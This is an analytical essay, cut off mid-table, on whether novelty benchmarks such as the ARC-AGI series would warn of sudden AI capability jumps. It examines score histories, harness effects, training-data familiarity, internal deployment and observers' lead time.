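# Whether novelty benchmarks would give advance warning of a sudden jump in AI capability

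## Novelty benchmarks, capability jumps and what counts as a warning

AI researchers measure their systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with agreed scoring. Most benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and software agents, use the kind of material found in the models' training data, such as professional exams, programming exercises, and questions about science or law. A novelty benchmark uses problems unlike any in a system's training data, so the system can't solve them by recall alone. The best-known series is ARC-AGI, a collection of abstract puzzles that are easy for people but have been hard for AI systems. The ARC Prize Foundation maintains the series and runs yearly competitions on it.

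A capability jump is a gain in ability much larger than the earlier trend would imply over the same time. A jump without warning would be a problem for AI safety because developers and governments would be building their safeguards after the dangers had appeared. Some people hope that scores on novelty benchmarks would rise early enough to give them time to prepare. Others expect the warning to fail, because laboratories keep results secret and use unreleased models themselves, or because the tests are badly set up or models already have top scores and can't improve on them.

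### Why unfamiliar problems might reveal more

A student can do well in a law exam by understanding the law or by having seen the past papers. The second explanation is always possible for a language model, because it is trained on a vast amount of text. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet, who later co-founded the ARC Prize, proposed a definition of intelligence to address this problem. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC puzzles, summarises his definition as skill-acquisition efficiency.

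Chollet's definition of intelligence gives little weight to skill alone, because a developer can produce skill with enough practice or built-in knowledge. It considers how much new skill a system gains, across what range of tasks and how unfamiliar those tasks are, relative to the knowledge it started with and the experience it needed. If two programs play a new card game equally well, one after a million practice hands and the other after twenty, a table of results would show a tie, but Chollet's definition would rate the second program far higher.

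There is a case that novelty benchmarks would give a warning. If a new method let systems work out rules they had never met, their scores on a knowledge test would barely move, because they already do well on it, but their scores on a novelty benchmark they had been failing might rise a lot. Large effects might follow, because original research and attacks on unfamiliar computer networks would call on the same ability. The ARC Prize Foundation holds that something like this has already happened. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the first ARC-AGI set as the only benchmark of its time to pinpoint the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

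*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a study of competing definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), raises the serious objection that Chollet's approach may tie intelligence so tightly to one class of abstraction puzzle that the benchmark measures little besides aptitude at those puzzles. Someone could then build a system that solves the puzzles without any wider gain in capability. A score alone also leaves out efficiency, which is central to Chollet's definition. The survey of ARC results found systems of similar accuracy whose efficiency differed more than a thousandfold.

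### One puzzle, from examples to answer

ARC puzzles require fluid abstraction, which means working out a new rule from a few observations and applying it to a new case. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. Each task gives a few demonstration pairs, typically three, each with an input grid and an output grid. The test taker must then construct the output for a new input. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell holds one of ten values, which people see as colours. Here is an invented puzzle in the same style, with 0 for an empty cell.

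```
          Input     Output

Pair A    3 0 0     0 0 0
          0 0 7     0 0 0
          0 0 0     3 0 7

Pair B    0 4 0     0 0 0
          0 0 0     0 4 0
          0 6 0     0 6 0

Pair C    2 0 0     0 0 0
          0 0 5     0 0 5
          0 0 0     2 0 0

Test      3 4 7     ?
          5 0 0
          0 0 5
```

In pair A both coloured cells end up in the bottom row, which fits both "move everything to the bottom row" and "everything falls". Pair B rules out the first, because the 4 stops in the middle row, on top of the 6. So cells fall until they meet the edge or another cell. Pair C has the same layout as pair A, with a 2 in place of the 3 and a 5 in place of the 7, but the 5 stays in mid-air. Only the colours differ, so the rule must be that 5s do not fall.

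In the test, the 3 already rests on a 5, so it stays where it is. The 4 has nothing beneath it, so it drops to the bottom. The 7 drops one row and lands on the other 5.

```
Answer    3 0 0
          5 0 7
          0 4 5
```

No pair shows a cell landing on a 5, so the solver has to combine the rules shown in pairs B and C. Guessing would almost certainly fail, because nine cells with ten possible values allow a billion answers and ARC permits two attempts. The only prior knowledge the solver needs is that objects persist and that unsupported things fall. Chollet and colleagues call such notions Core Knowledge, which children typically have before the age of four. Solving this puzzle would help little with the next one, because every ARC task follows a different logic.

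Training on similar puzzles can make a benchmark less novel, though. A developer can have a model write and solve thousands of ARC-style puzzles, check the answers with a program, train on the successful reasoning and repeat the process. After millions of puzzles, few test items differ much from everything in the training data. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this has happened to its two older sets, whether by accident or by design. One clue is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code in its reasoning, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta, although its prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colour code. Chollet and colleagues concede that they cannot say how much such familiarity added to the scores.

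### The vocabulary of testing

A test's floor is the range near zero where it cannot distinguish between weak systems. When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, in March 2026, the leading models all scored between 0.1% and 0.5%, differences too small to show a trend. A test is saturated when top systems score so near the maximum that it cannot register further gains. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found saturation in nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks. The paper distinguishes this from stagnation, where the top models cluster at a lower score and a new kind of model may start scores rising again. A test at its floor can be stagnant in this sense, so a long run of scores near zero is poor evidence that they will stay there.

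A model's score can depend greatly on the harness, the software that controls what the model sees, remembers and may use during a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scores 62.7% with a harness that carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9% with one that also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves. Both scores come from a semi-private set of problems, which the organisers withhold from the public but show to commercial models through their interfaces, at a small risk of leakage.

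Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work, before or without public release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public could use it. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), Charnock, Moreno and colleagues define the term more broadly to include any model that does privileged work inside a laboratory, such as AI research or making training data, even if customers can use the same model. The broader definition is useful because a released model can still have effects inside the company that nobody outside sees.

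### Three kinds of jump

People use "jump" for a leap in a model's underlying ability, its test score or its effects on the world. Any one of these can happen without the others. For example, a model's ability would jump if retraining let it learn a rule from half as many examples. But its score on a puzzle test could stay at 2% if the puzzles were still too hard, and nothing would change outside the company if it kept the model to itself.

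In April an engineer changes the harness so that the model keeps its notes between moves, and the score rises from 2% to 30%, though the model itself is unchanged. Anyone who watched only the score would date the advance to April, three months late. In September the company cuts its price by 90%. Customers then give the model a lot of work and some of them lay off staff, although neither its ability nor its score has changed since the spring.

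The April case has a real counterpart. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored low on the benchmark's puzzle games, even though it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. Enabling one setting to retain the model's reasoning and another to compress long histories tripled the score. The model had not improved, because the earlier score had understated its ability.

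Because customers use a model together with its harness, a better harness can count as a real gain in ability if the gain carries over to other work. Often it does not. With a harness from researchers at Duke University, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one ARC-AGI-3 game and stayed at 0.0% on another. Some cases cannot be classified. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) built a system on an open model that reached 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3's. He credits many complementary choices in design, training and running, with no single component responsible. When a high score builds up this way, the ability may not have arrived on any particular day.

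### Lead time, and for whom

Lead time is the time between when a signal becomes visible to an observer and when the effect it warns of occurs. A developer sees a score on the day its staff run the test. An outside assessor with access, such as a government institute, sees it when the developer shares it or lets the assessor run the test. Everyone else sees it when it is published. Suppose that staff notice a jump in the score on 1 January, tell an assessor a month later and publish the score six months after noticing the jump. If the first serious effect comes on 1 October, the developer has nine months of lead time, the assessor has eight and the public has three.

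| Observer | Lead time | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | *E* − *S* | 9 months |
| Assessor with access | *E* − *S* − *A* | 8 months |
| Public | *E* − *S* − *P* | 3 months |

A warning is useful only if its lead time exceeds the time needed to respond. If hospitals and power companies need four months to strengthen their defences, publication came a month too late, and this signal could have helped them only if the developer or the assessor had passed it on earlier. Public lead time can even be negative, because an effect that begins inside the laboratory, such as the new model speeding up the company's own research, may be well under way before anyone publishes a score.

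How long *P* will be depends partly on what companies do with their best systems. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer on this point in interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, and participants also named pressures against secrecy: the need to earn money from models, leaks by insiders, and a culture of boasting about results.

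*S* is also uncertain, because a test gives no signal until somebody runs it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, points out that the public learns what released systems can do at or shortly after release, but that it is unclear whether developers assess their internal systems in the same way. If developers test late, everyone, including the developers, loses lead time.

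Charnock and colleagues propose limiting the delay by having developers report benchmark scores for internal models at each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. In the example, public reports on that schedule would cut *P* from six months to about three and double the public's lead time. They have in mind RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which test research engineering and software work, but a developer could add a novelty benchmark.

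### Four hypotheses

Scores on novelty benchmarks might move before the effects of a capability jump, with them, after them, or in no steady relation to them.

If scores move first, a benchmark should depart from its earlier trend before measures of effects, such as revenue from AI work or the number of serious security incidents, depart from theirs. One such case could be luck, but several with a similar gap would be hard to dismiss as luck. If scores move with the effects, both should rise at about the same time, most likely because the company announces the score on the day it releases the model.

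A model that does consequential and unfamiliar work while scoring near the bottom of the scale would be evidence that scores lag. GPT-5.6 Sol's mathematics is one such observation, although the results from OpenAI's two settings suggest that the harness caused much of the lag. If scores have no steady relation to effects, some jumps in effects should occur without any change in scores, and some jumps in scores should have no effects, with no pattern that anyone could have used at the time.

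Whether a benchmark gives advance warning can depend on the observer. If a company's staff see a score in January and the company publishes it alongside the product in July, the staff learn of the score months before the product's effects, while the public learns of it as the effects begin. The answer also depends on which effect is counted. A mathematical proof, a rise in revenue and a cyberattack may come many months apart, so an analyst who chooses among them after seeing the scores can make almost any benchmark seem to have given advance warning.

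A benchmark can miss a jump because scores are stuck at the floor, because they are already saturated, or because internal results go unpublished. It can also raise too many false alarms. A benchmark that signalled a jump every quarter would never miss one, but it would be useless. Suppose that real jumps occur in 5 quarters out of 100, and that a test signals a jump in 90% of those quarters and in 10% of the others, perhaps because the test harness changed or a model was trained on similar puzzles. On average, the test will give 4.5 true alarms and 9.5 false ones, so about one alarm in three will be real. Responding to every alarm is then worthwhile only if the harm avoided in a real case is more than about three times the cost of a response.

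This affects where to set an early-warning threshold, a level below the point of danger at which preparations should start. A lower threshold gives more lead time but also more false alarms. A company that has twice delayed a product over false alarms caused by a harness setting will probably want more proof the next time, and waiting for that proof uses up some of the extra lead time.

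## What the static puzzles ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 signalled

On 20 December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's then-unreleased reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year. If novelty benchmarks can warn of a capability jump, some warning should appear in the months before that date. ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format, appeared in March 2025. Its scores rose through many intermediate values, so its record can be compared with that of ARC-AGI-1.

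### From 0% to 87.5%

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 2% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 18% |
| December 2024 | o1, high effort | 32% |
| 18 December 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a search program | 53.6% |
| 20 December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 attempts per puzzle | 75.7% |
| 20 December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 attempts per puzzle | 87.5% |
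| April 2025 | o3 as released, medium effort | 53% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 86.2% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% |

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 barely moved between 2020 and early 2024, although developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold in that period, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025). The early scores come from a list by Mike Knoop, co-founder of ARC Prize, which Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) reproduced on the day OpenAI announced o3.

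Much simpler programs did better. The winner of a 2020 competition reached 20% by brute-force search, trying combinations of hand-written grid operations until one reproduced the demonstration pairs. Together, that year's entries solved 49% of the private puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* links the benchmark's weakness against brute-force search to its shallow puzzles, most of which need only one or two steps of reasoning.

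In early 2024, an observer could have concluded from the flat scores that larger models of the same kind were not acquiring fluid abstraction, and that any rise would have to come from a different method. The observer could not have predicted from those scores when the rise would happen.

The different method appeared in public over the following months. The first ARC Prize competition opened in June 2024, and ARC Prize announced a record of 39% on 21 June and one above 40% on 19 July. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best score on the private set rose from 33% to 55.5% over the whole competition. The leading entries did extra work on each puzzle during the test. Test-time training, for example, briefly retrains a model on the demonstration pairs of the puzzle it is solving. An open-source entry using this technique reached 53.5%.

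Another route to higher scores needed no retraining. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), which came out two days before the o3 result, describes a system by the programmer Jeremy Berman. For each puzzle, the system had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Python programs, ran them on the demonstration pairs, kept the best and asked for variations on those, up to a total of 500 programs. Claude scored 14% alone and 53.6% with Berman's search.

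These public systems were precursors to o3. Some came out months before it, and they relied on the same broad idea of spending more computation on each problem. Extrapolating from them would still have been difficult. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt reached 43% by having GPT-4o write 2,048 programs per puzzle. He found that each doubling of the number of programs added a roughly constant number of points. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) estimated that beating the benchmark this way would take over 100 million programs per puzzle, and concluded that the field needed new ideas. Three months later, the o3 preview reached 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle, each averaging about 55,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning.

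The size of the jump depends on the comparison. The preview's cheaper run scored 71 points above GPT-4o, 44 above o1 at high effort and 22 above Berman's system. Knoop also lists o1 Pro, a more expensive version of o1, at about 50%, although it scored 23.3% in a later ARC Prize run at low effort. The test had only 100 puzzles, so chance could move a score near 75% by about eight points either way, which is too little to explain any of these gaps.

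The jump also looks smaller because existing software could already solve most of the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) mentions that a large ensemble of low-cost competition entries could by then score 81% on the private set. In December, for the first time, a single model could do this well without a puzzle-solving program around it. The same model was also much better at mathematics and programming, which the ARC score alone could not have revealed.

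### Objections to the o3 result

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, set out the main objections a day later in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024). OpenAI had trained the preview on 300 of the 400 public training puzzles, but the benchmark is based on the assumption that a solver needs almost no practice in the domain. ARC Prize had disclosed this training and acknowledged that it had not tested a version without it, so it could not say how much the training had helped.

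Tuning a model on the public training puzzles is partly defensible, because those puzzles exist to teach the format and the Core Knowledge that the test assumes, and the scored puzzles follow different rules. The objection is strongest when o3 is compared with GPT-4o and o1, because Knoop's list marks only the o3 scores as "tuned".

The other complaint was about cost. ARC Prize now estimates that six attempts at a puzzle cost $26 and 1,024 attempts cost $4,560, while a person would solve one for about $5. The 75.7% run was said to meet the public leaderboard's spending limit of $10,000 for 500 puzzles, but it did so only at the prices assumed in December 2024. At the revised prices, the semi-private and public puzzles together cost about $69,000.

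Mitchell first called the method "brute-force compute" but then withdrew the term in favour of heuristic search, because the model chooses sensible lines of reasoning to explore and does not try everything. ARC Prize answered the general charge of brute force by saying that no amount of extra computing would have brought GPT-4 to the same score. The two runs support this reply. The larger run used about 172 times as much computing and scored 11.8 points higher, or roughly 1.6 points for each doubling. The smaller run already showed most of the advance over earlier models.

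Mitchell's deepest question was whether o3 solved the puzzles using abstractions that would carry over to other settings. Nobody outside OpenAI could answer it at the time, and the later experiments described below only partly resolve it.

### Whether other tests also registered the change

The ARC Prize Foundation's claim in *ARC-AGI-3* that ARC-AGI-1 alone could "precisely identify" the arrival of reasoning models is open to question.

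Scores on other tests jumped the same day. Interconnects lists a rise from 2% to 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. The preview also scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix problems in real software, and its rating on the programming site Codeforces put it among roughly the top 200 human competitors.

The record from September 2024 supports the claim even less. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, scored 18% on the semi-private puzzles, only about four puzzles more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model and scored 14%. o1-preview also took more than ten times as long. Yet o1 did impressively on competition mathematics and programming, and ARC Prize asked what could explain the "massive difference". It judged that o1 had moved from memorising answers to memorising reasoning and was no departure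 from the older approach. People who followed the mathematics scores that autumn would have noticed that a new kind of model had arrived, but they would have had little reason to think so from ARC-AGI-1 alone.

The foundation can reasonably reply that added knowledge or practice can raise scores on mathematics and programming tests, and that FrontierMath was only six weeks old and had no earlier trend for comparison. Language models had scored near zero on ARC-AGI-1 for five years, even as they grew larger and gained knowledge. The rise to 75.7% was therefore better evidence of a new ability than a similar rise on another test.

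The claim is defensible on that narrower reading, but it becomes close to true by definition. ARC Prize called ARC-AGI "the only benchmark specifically designed to measure adaptability to novelty", and if no other benchmark measures this, no other benchmark could detect a change in it. "Precisely" is also too strong, because the best scores in one month were 32%, 53.6%, 75.7% or 87.5%, depending on the model, the software around it and the budget.

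### How much notice the score gave

The o3 score recorded an ability that the model already had when ARC Prize tested it. OpenAI's staff presumably knew of the ability earlier, but the public learned of the model and its score together, because OpenAI had invited the foundation to present the result at a launch event.

The public got some notice of o3 before being able to use it. OpenAI released the model on 16 April 2025, almost four months after announcing it. The company confirmed that the released model was different from the preview and used less computation at test time, and that its developers had not trained it directly on ARC puzzles. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort.

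At high effort, the released model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left this figure off its leaderboard because the model tended to return answers to the easier puzzles first. If the missing answers count as failures, the score is about 30%. So the model customers received scored no better than Berman's search program had in December. We can't tell from the lower scores how much the practice puzzles had helped the preview, because the model and its computing budget had also changed.

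A product came close to the preview's top score about a year later. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reported 86.2% on ARC-AGI-1 for GPT-5.2 Thinking, against the preview's 87.5%. The newsletter article *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* calls the efficiency gains stark, since such a score had cost about $4,500 per puzzle a year earlier. The preview's high cost, usually treated as a reason to discount it, was an advantage for early warning, because a result too expensive to sell showed what would be affordable later.

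The foundation itself emphasises one effect, the spread of coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which write and change software with little supervision. *ARC-AGI-3* credits the two puzzle sets with signalling and quantifying this development from late 2024 to late 2025. If the effect is the wide use of these tools by the end of 2025, the o3 score preceded it by up to a year.

That lead time is useful, but two things weaken it as evidence for the benchmark. First, the foundation chose the effect after the fact. Someone who had chosen competition mathematics would have found no lead, because those results were already strong in September 2024. Second, the same announcement included a jump on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and an observer interested in the future of programming would have learned more from that than from ARC-AGI-1. Interconnects did predict changes to many software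 engineering jobs that day, based on the whole set of results. ARC-AGI-1 added evidence that the gains extended beyond material the model had practised.

### The climb on ARC-AGI-2

Many ARC-AGI-1 puzzles have a single rule, such as "objects fall down". ARC-AGI-2 puzzles combine several interacting rules, make later steps depend on earlier ones, or change a rule according to its surroundings. At least two members of the public solved each puzzle, and people took 2.7 minutes on average. AI systems' scores fell back to almost zero on ARC-AGI-2.

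| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3, medium effort | 3.0% |
| November 2025 | Best competition entry (private set) | 24.0% |
| Early December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| 5 December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 52.9% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 83.3% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
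| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |

In May 2025, AI scores on ARC-AGI-2 were near zero. Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5% as noise. In their results, the brute-force program that won in 2020 scored 1.6% and o3 scored 3.0%, a difference of about two puzzles in a set of 120, although the same two systems were 36 points apart on ARC-AGI-1. An observer could infer that o3's new ability did not extend to puzzles with several interacting rules, but could not tell from the score how soon a later model would solve them.

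By early December, scores had risen sharply. ARC Prize (2025) reported 24% for a small open-source competition entry that cost $0.20 per puzzle, 31% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Several developers were well above the floor at the same time, so a lucky result or an error in one company's test could not explain the rise. The company Poetiq had also built a harness that made Gemini 3 Pro check and revise its answers, which raised its score from 31% to 54% and its cost from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle.

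This was the first point at which anyone could have drawn a trend line for ARC-AGI-2, and it would have underestimated the progress that followed. From mid-May to early December, the best score of a model without an added harness rose by about five points a month. At that pace it would have reached 83% around September 2026, but according to IntuitionLabs, GPT-5.4 Pro reached that score in March, about six months earlier. After that the monthly gains shrank, and ARC Prize's *Results* show a rise of only 6.6 points between June and November 2026. By the spring, an observer could reasonably have concluded that static puzzles were nearly solved and that the next large advance would have to show up on another test.

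The climb was gradual only compared with o3's leap, and it looked less gradual within one company. OpenAI's score tripled from 17.6% with GPT-5.1 to 52.9% with its successor, GPT-5.2. Between the same two models, OpenAI reported that scores rose from 50.8% to 55.6% on SWE-bench Pro and from 31.0% to 40.3% on the main part of FrontierMath. The score on GDPval, which compares a model's work with that of professionals in 44 occupations, rose from 38.8% to 70.9%, although the lower figure is for the older GPT-5.

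Percentages on different tests are not directly comparable, because a given improvement raises a score most when many problems are only slightly too hard for the model. Still, someone who took the 35-point rise on ARC-AGI-2 as a sign of a general capability jump would have expected programming scores to rise by more than five points. The result for professional work fits such a jump better. An observer with only the puzzle score could not have known which of these results to expect.

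On both benchmarks, models inside elaborate software (a harness) reached a given level before models alone did. GPT-4o with Greenblatt's search scored 43% on ARC-AGI-1 by September 2024, and the released o3 scored 41% to 53% in April 2025. On ARC-AGI-2, Poetiq's harness reached 54%, and GPT-5.2 reached nearly the same score less than a month later. The best score with any harness may therefore be a better early signal than the best score of a model alone. But two cases are weak support, and the lead in the second was too short to be useful.

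### Training data that covered the puzzles

The rise in scores on both tests would mean less if the puzzles were no longer novel to the models. Gemini 3 Deep Think used the ARC colour code without being prompted to, which suggests the puzzles were familiar, but this does not show how many points that familiarity added.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) replaced each digit in the public evaluation puzzles with a symbol, so that 0 became an exclamation mark, 1 a question mark, and so on. The digits are arbitrary labels, so the logic of each puzzle stayed the same. They then gave both versions to GPT-5.2 at medium effort, twice each.

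On ARC-AGI-1, the model averaged 79% when the puzzles were encoded with digits and 65% when they were encoded with symbols. On ARC-AGI-2, switching from digits to symbols cut its average by about a third, from 23% to 15%. The researchers conclude that training on ARC puzzles had fitted the model to the usual digit encoding.

They call the experiment preliminary, and it could overstate or understate the effect of familiarity. Models may handle digits better than punctuation for reasons unrelated to ARC, which would exaggerate the effect. But changing the labels leaves the underlying rule the same, so the lower scores would still include any advantage from having practised similar rules.

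The same group used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside", to examine how models reach correct answers. Each model had to give its rule along with its answer. The released o3 got 75.6% of the grids right and people got 73%. About 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or relied on an unintended pattern, compared with about 7% for people. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. This rule fitted all the demonstrations but failed on the test grid.

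The comparison with people is imperfect, because the researchers could not classify about 19% of the human rules. Scores can also understate a model's ability as well as overstate it, as happened when the researchers showed the models pictures instead of digits. With programming tools, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29%, often because it misread the image.

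None of this explains away the jump of December 2024. Even if 27% of the preview's correct answers on ARC-AGI-1 had also rested on bad rules, removing them would leave a score of about 55%, far above GPT-4o's 5%. GPT-5.2's score of 65% with unfamiliar symbols is further evidence of a large gain that does not depend on the encoding.

The later scores are harder to interpret. Beger and colleagues ran their symbol test on GPT-5.2, before the models that scored above 80% on ARC-AGI-2. Developers had another year to generate and train on similar puzzles, so part of the rise from 53% to 95.8% may reflect practice. Low scores are still mostly informative, because a model that fails the puzzles after training on many like them probably lacks the ability. But an early warning would have to come from rising scores, and practice makes those somewhat weaker evidence of ability.

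## What the ARC-AGI-3 games showed in 2026, and when

The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026, when the static puzzles were nearly solved. In the new benchmark, a system has to work out the rules of small games by playing them. The best score under the foundation's standard conditions rose from 0.5% at launch to 62.7% in early September. Over the same months, some of the models tested proved open mathematical conjectures and broke into simulated computer networks, so we can check whether the game scores or these other abilities rose first.

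### Games without instructions

In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn the player presses one of five keys, undoes a move or clicks on a cell, though not every game allows all of these. The grid changes only after a move, so quick reflexes don't help. A language model receives each grid as text. The testers tell it only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win.

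A hypothetical game opens with a small blue square, a strip of grey cells and a red frame with a gap in one side. The first key moves the square up and the second down. When the square touches the grey strip, the frame makes a quarter turn. After two touches the gap faces the square, which can then enter the frame, and a new level appears. The player now knows that grey cells turn the frame and that entering the frame wins the level. Level two has two frames, and entering the wrong one sends the square back to the start.

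This game is an invented example, but it requires the four abilities that *ARC-AGI-3* lists: exploring, modelling how the game works, working out the goal and planning moves to reach it. The older puzzles mainly tested modelling, because they supplied the examples and made the task clear. Later game levels combine the rules of earlier ones, so a player also has to remember what it has learned.

To keep the games unfamiliar, the designers avoided similarities to existing video games and left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They checked that two games differed enough by asking whether one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. They also required that random moves almost never complete a level, apart from some easy opening levels.

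The foundation published 25 of the games, put 55 in a semi-private set, and kept another 55 for its competition. Ten members of the public tried each game without training. The foundation accepted a game only if at least two of them completed every level, and for many games six or more did. Each game can therefore be solved without training, but a typical person does not solve all of them. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, under a formula that compares a player's number of moves with a human baseline.

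### From below 1% to 79%

The standard harness in the table keeps only a model's own notes. Provider harnesses add the developer's memory tools and give much higher scores.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Claude Opus 4.6, best of four models | 0.50% | – |
| 1 May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
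| 24 July | Claude Opus 5, high effort | 30.2% | – |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The two November scores for the standard harness come from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter articles *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (both 2026). With the standard harness for both models, the score rises 55 points from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6. The rise appears to be 92 points on ARC Prize's results page, which lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6. The page gives only one number per model and does not name the harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own launch coverage compared these two figures without a caveat about the harness.

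Until June, the scores contained almost no information about progress. Each of the 55 games is worth up to 1.8 points, so Opus 4.6's 0.50% is about a quarter of the points for one game. The blogger ddxgz reports that its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 0.18%, although it had improved on many other benchmarks. Differences this small may be due to chance, because ARC Prize publishes the result of a single run rather than an average.

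The recordings of play contained more information than the scores. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize wrote out a winning strategy for each public game and had coding agents compare it with the models' recorded reasoning to find where the models went wrong. A month later, ARC Prize announced the result for Opus 4.8 in a post shared on Hacker News (szatkus1, 2026, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*). The score of 1.5% was still worth less than one game, but ARC Prize noted that the new model interpreted the screen as objects and systems, while Opus 4.7 had interpreted it as pictures, and that it got through early levels before settling on a wrong sub-goal. In hindsight this looks like an early sign of the rise, but in June nobody could have known whether the remaining errors would take a month or several years to fix.

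GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on 9 July, equivalent to about four games, was the first score clearly above the floor. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* describes Sol as the first verified frontier model to solve a whole game. Two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), it completed five public games that no model had beaten before. ARC Prize had time to test it only at high reasoning effort, one setting below the maximum used on the older puzzles, so 30.2% may understate the model's ability.

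GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, eight weeks after Sol's score. The best published score rose by 55 points in that time. Counting from Opus 4.8's 1.5%, the rise took just over thirteen weeks. Part of the last increase came from extra reasoning, since Astra scored 54.8% at the high effort setting used for Opus 5. That is still 25 points more than Opus 5 had scored six weeks earlier.

The earlier scores would not have supported a useful forecast of Astra's. On 9 July, a straight line from the launch score through Sol's gave a forecast of about 12% for 3 September. Assuming that the best score would keep doubling about every 27 days, as it had since March, gave 33%. After Opus 5's result, a straight line through the two July scores gave 91%. By late July, scores were clearly rising quickly, but it was unclear whether the next leading model would solve a fifth of the games or nearly all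 of them.

ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models could do, partly because it needed so few moves. Before the launch, the foundation had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people even when they won. With OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. A system trying moves at random until something worked would have needed more. Astra also kept notes in a compact shorthand of its own, recording where objects were and which moves had to come next.

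Other tests showed a much smaller change at the same time. Between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, OpenAI's best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose only from 92.5% to 95.0%, because there was little left to gain. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) adds that the independent Artificial Analysis ranking placed Astra third for general intelligence, five points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Either the games detected a broad advance that the other measures barely registered, or much of the advance was specific to tasks like the games. The scores are consistent with both explanations, so deciding between them requires evidence from other kinds of work.

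### Mathematics came before the scores

| Made public (2026) | Achievement | That model's score, standard harness | Best published score then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | GPT-5.5 completes a simulated attack on a weakly defended network | 0.43% | about 0.5% |
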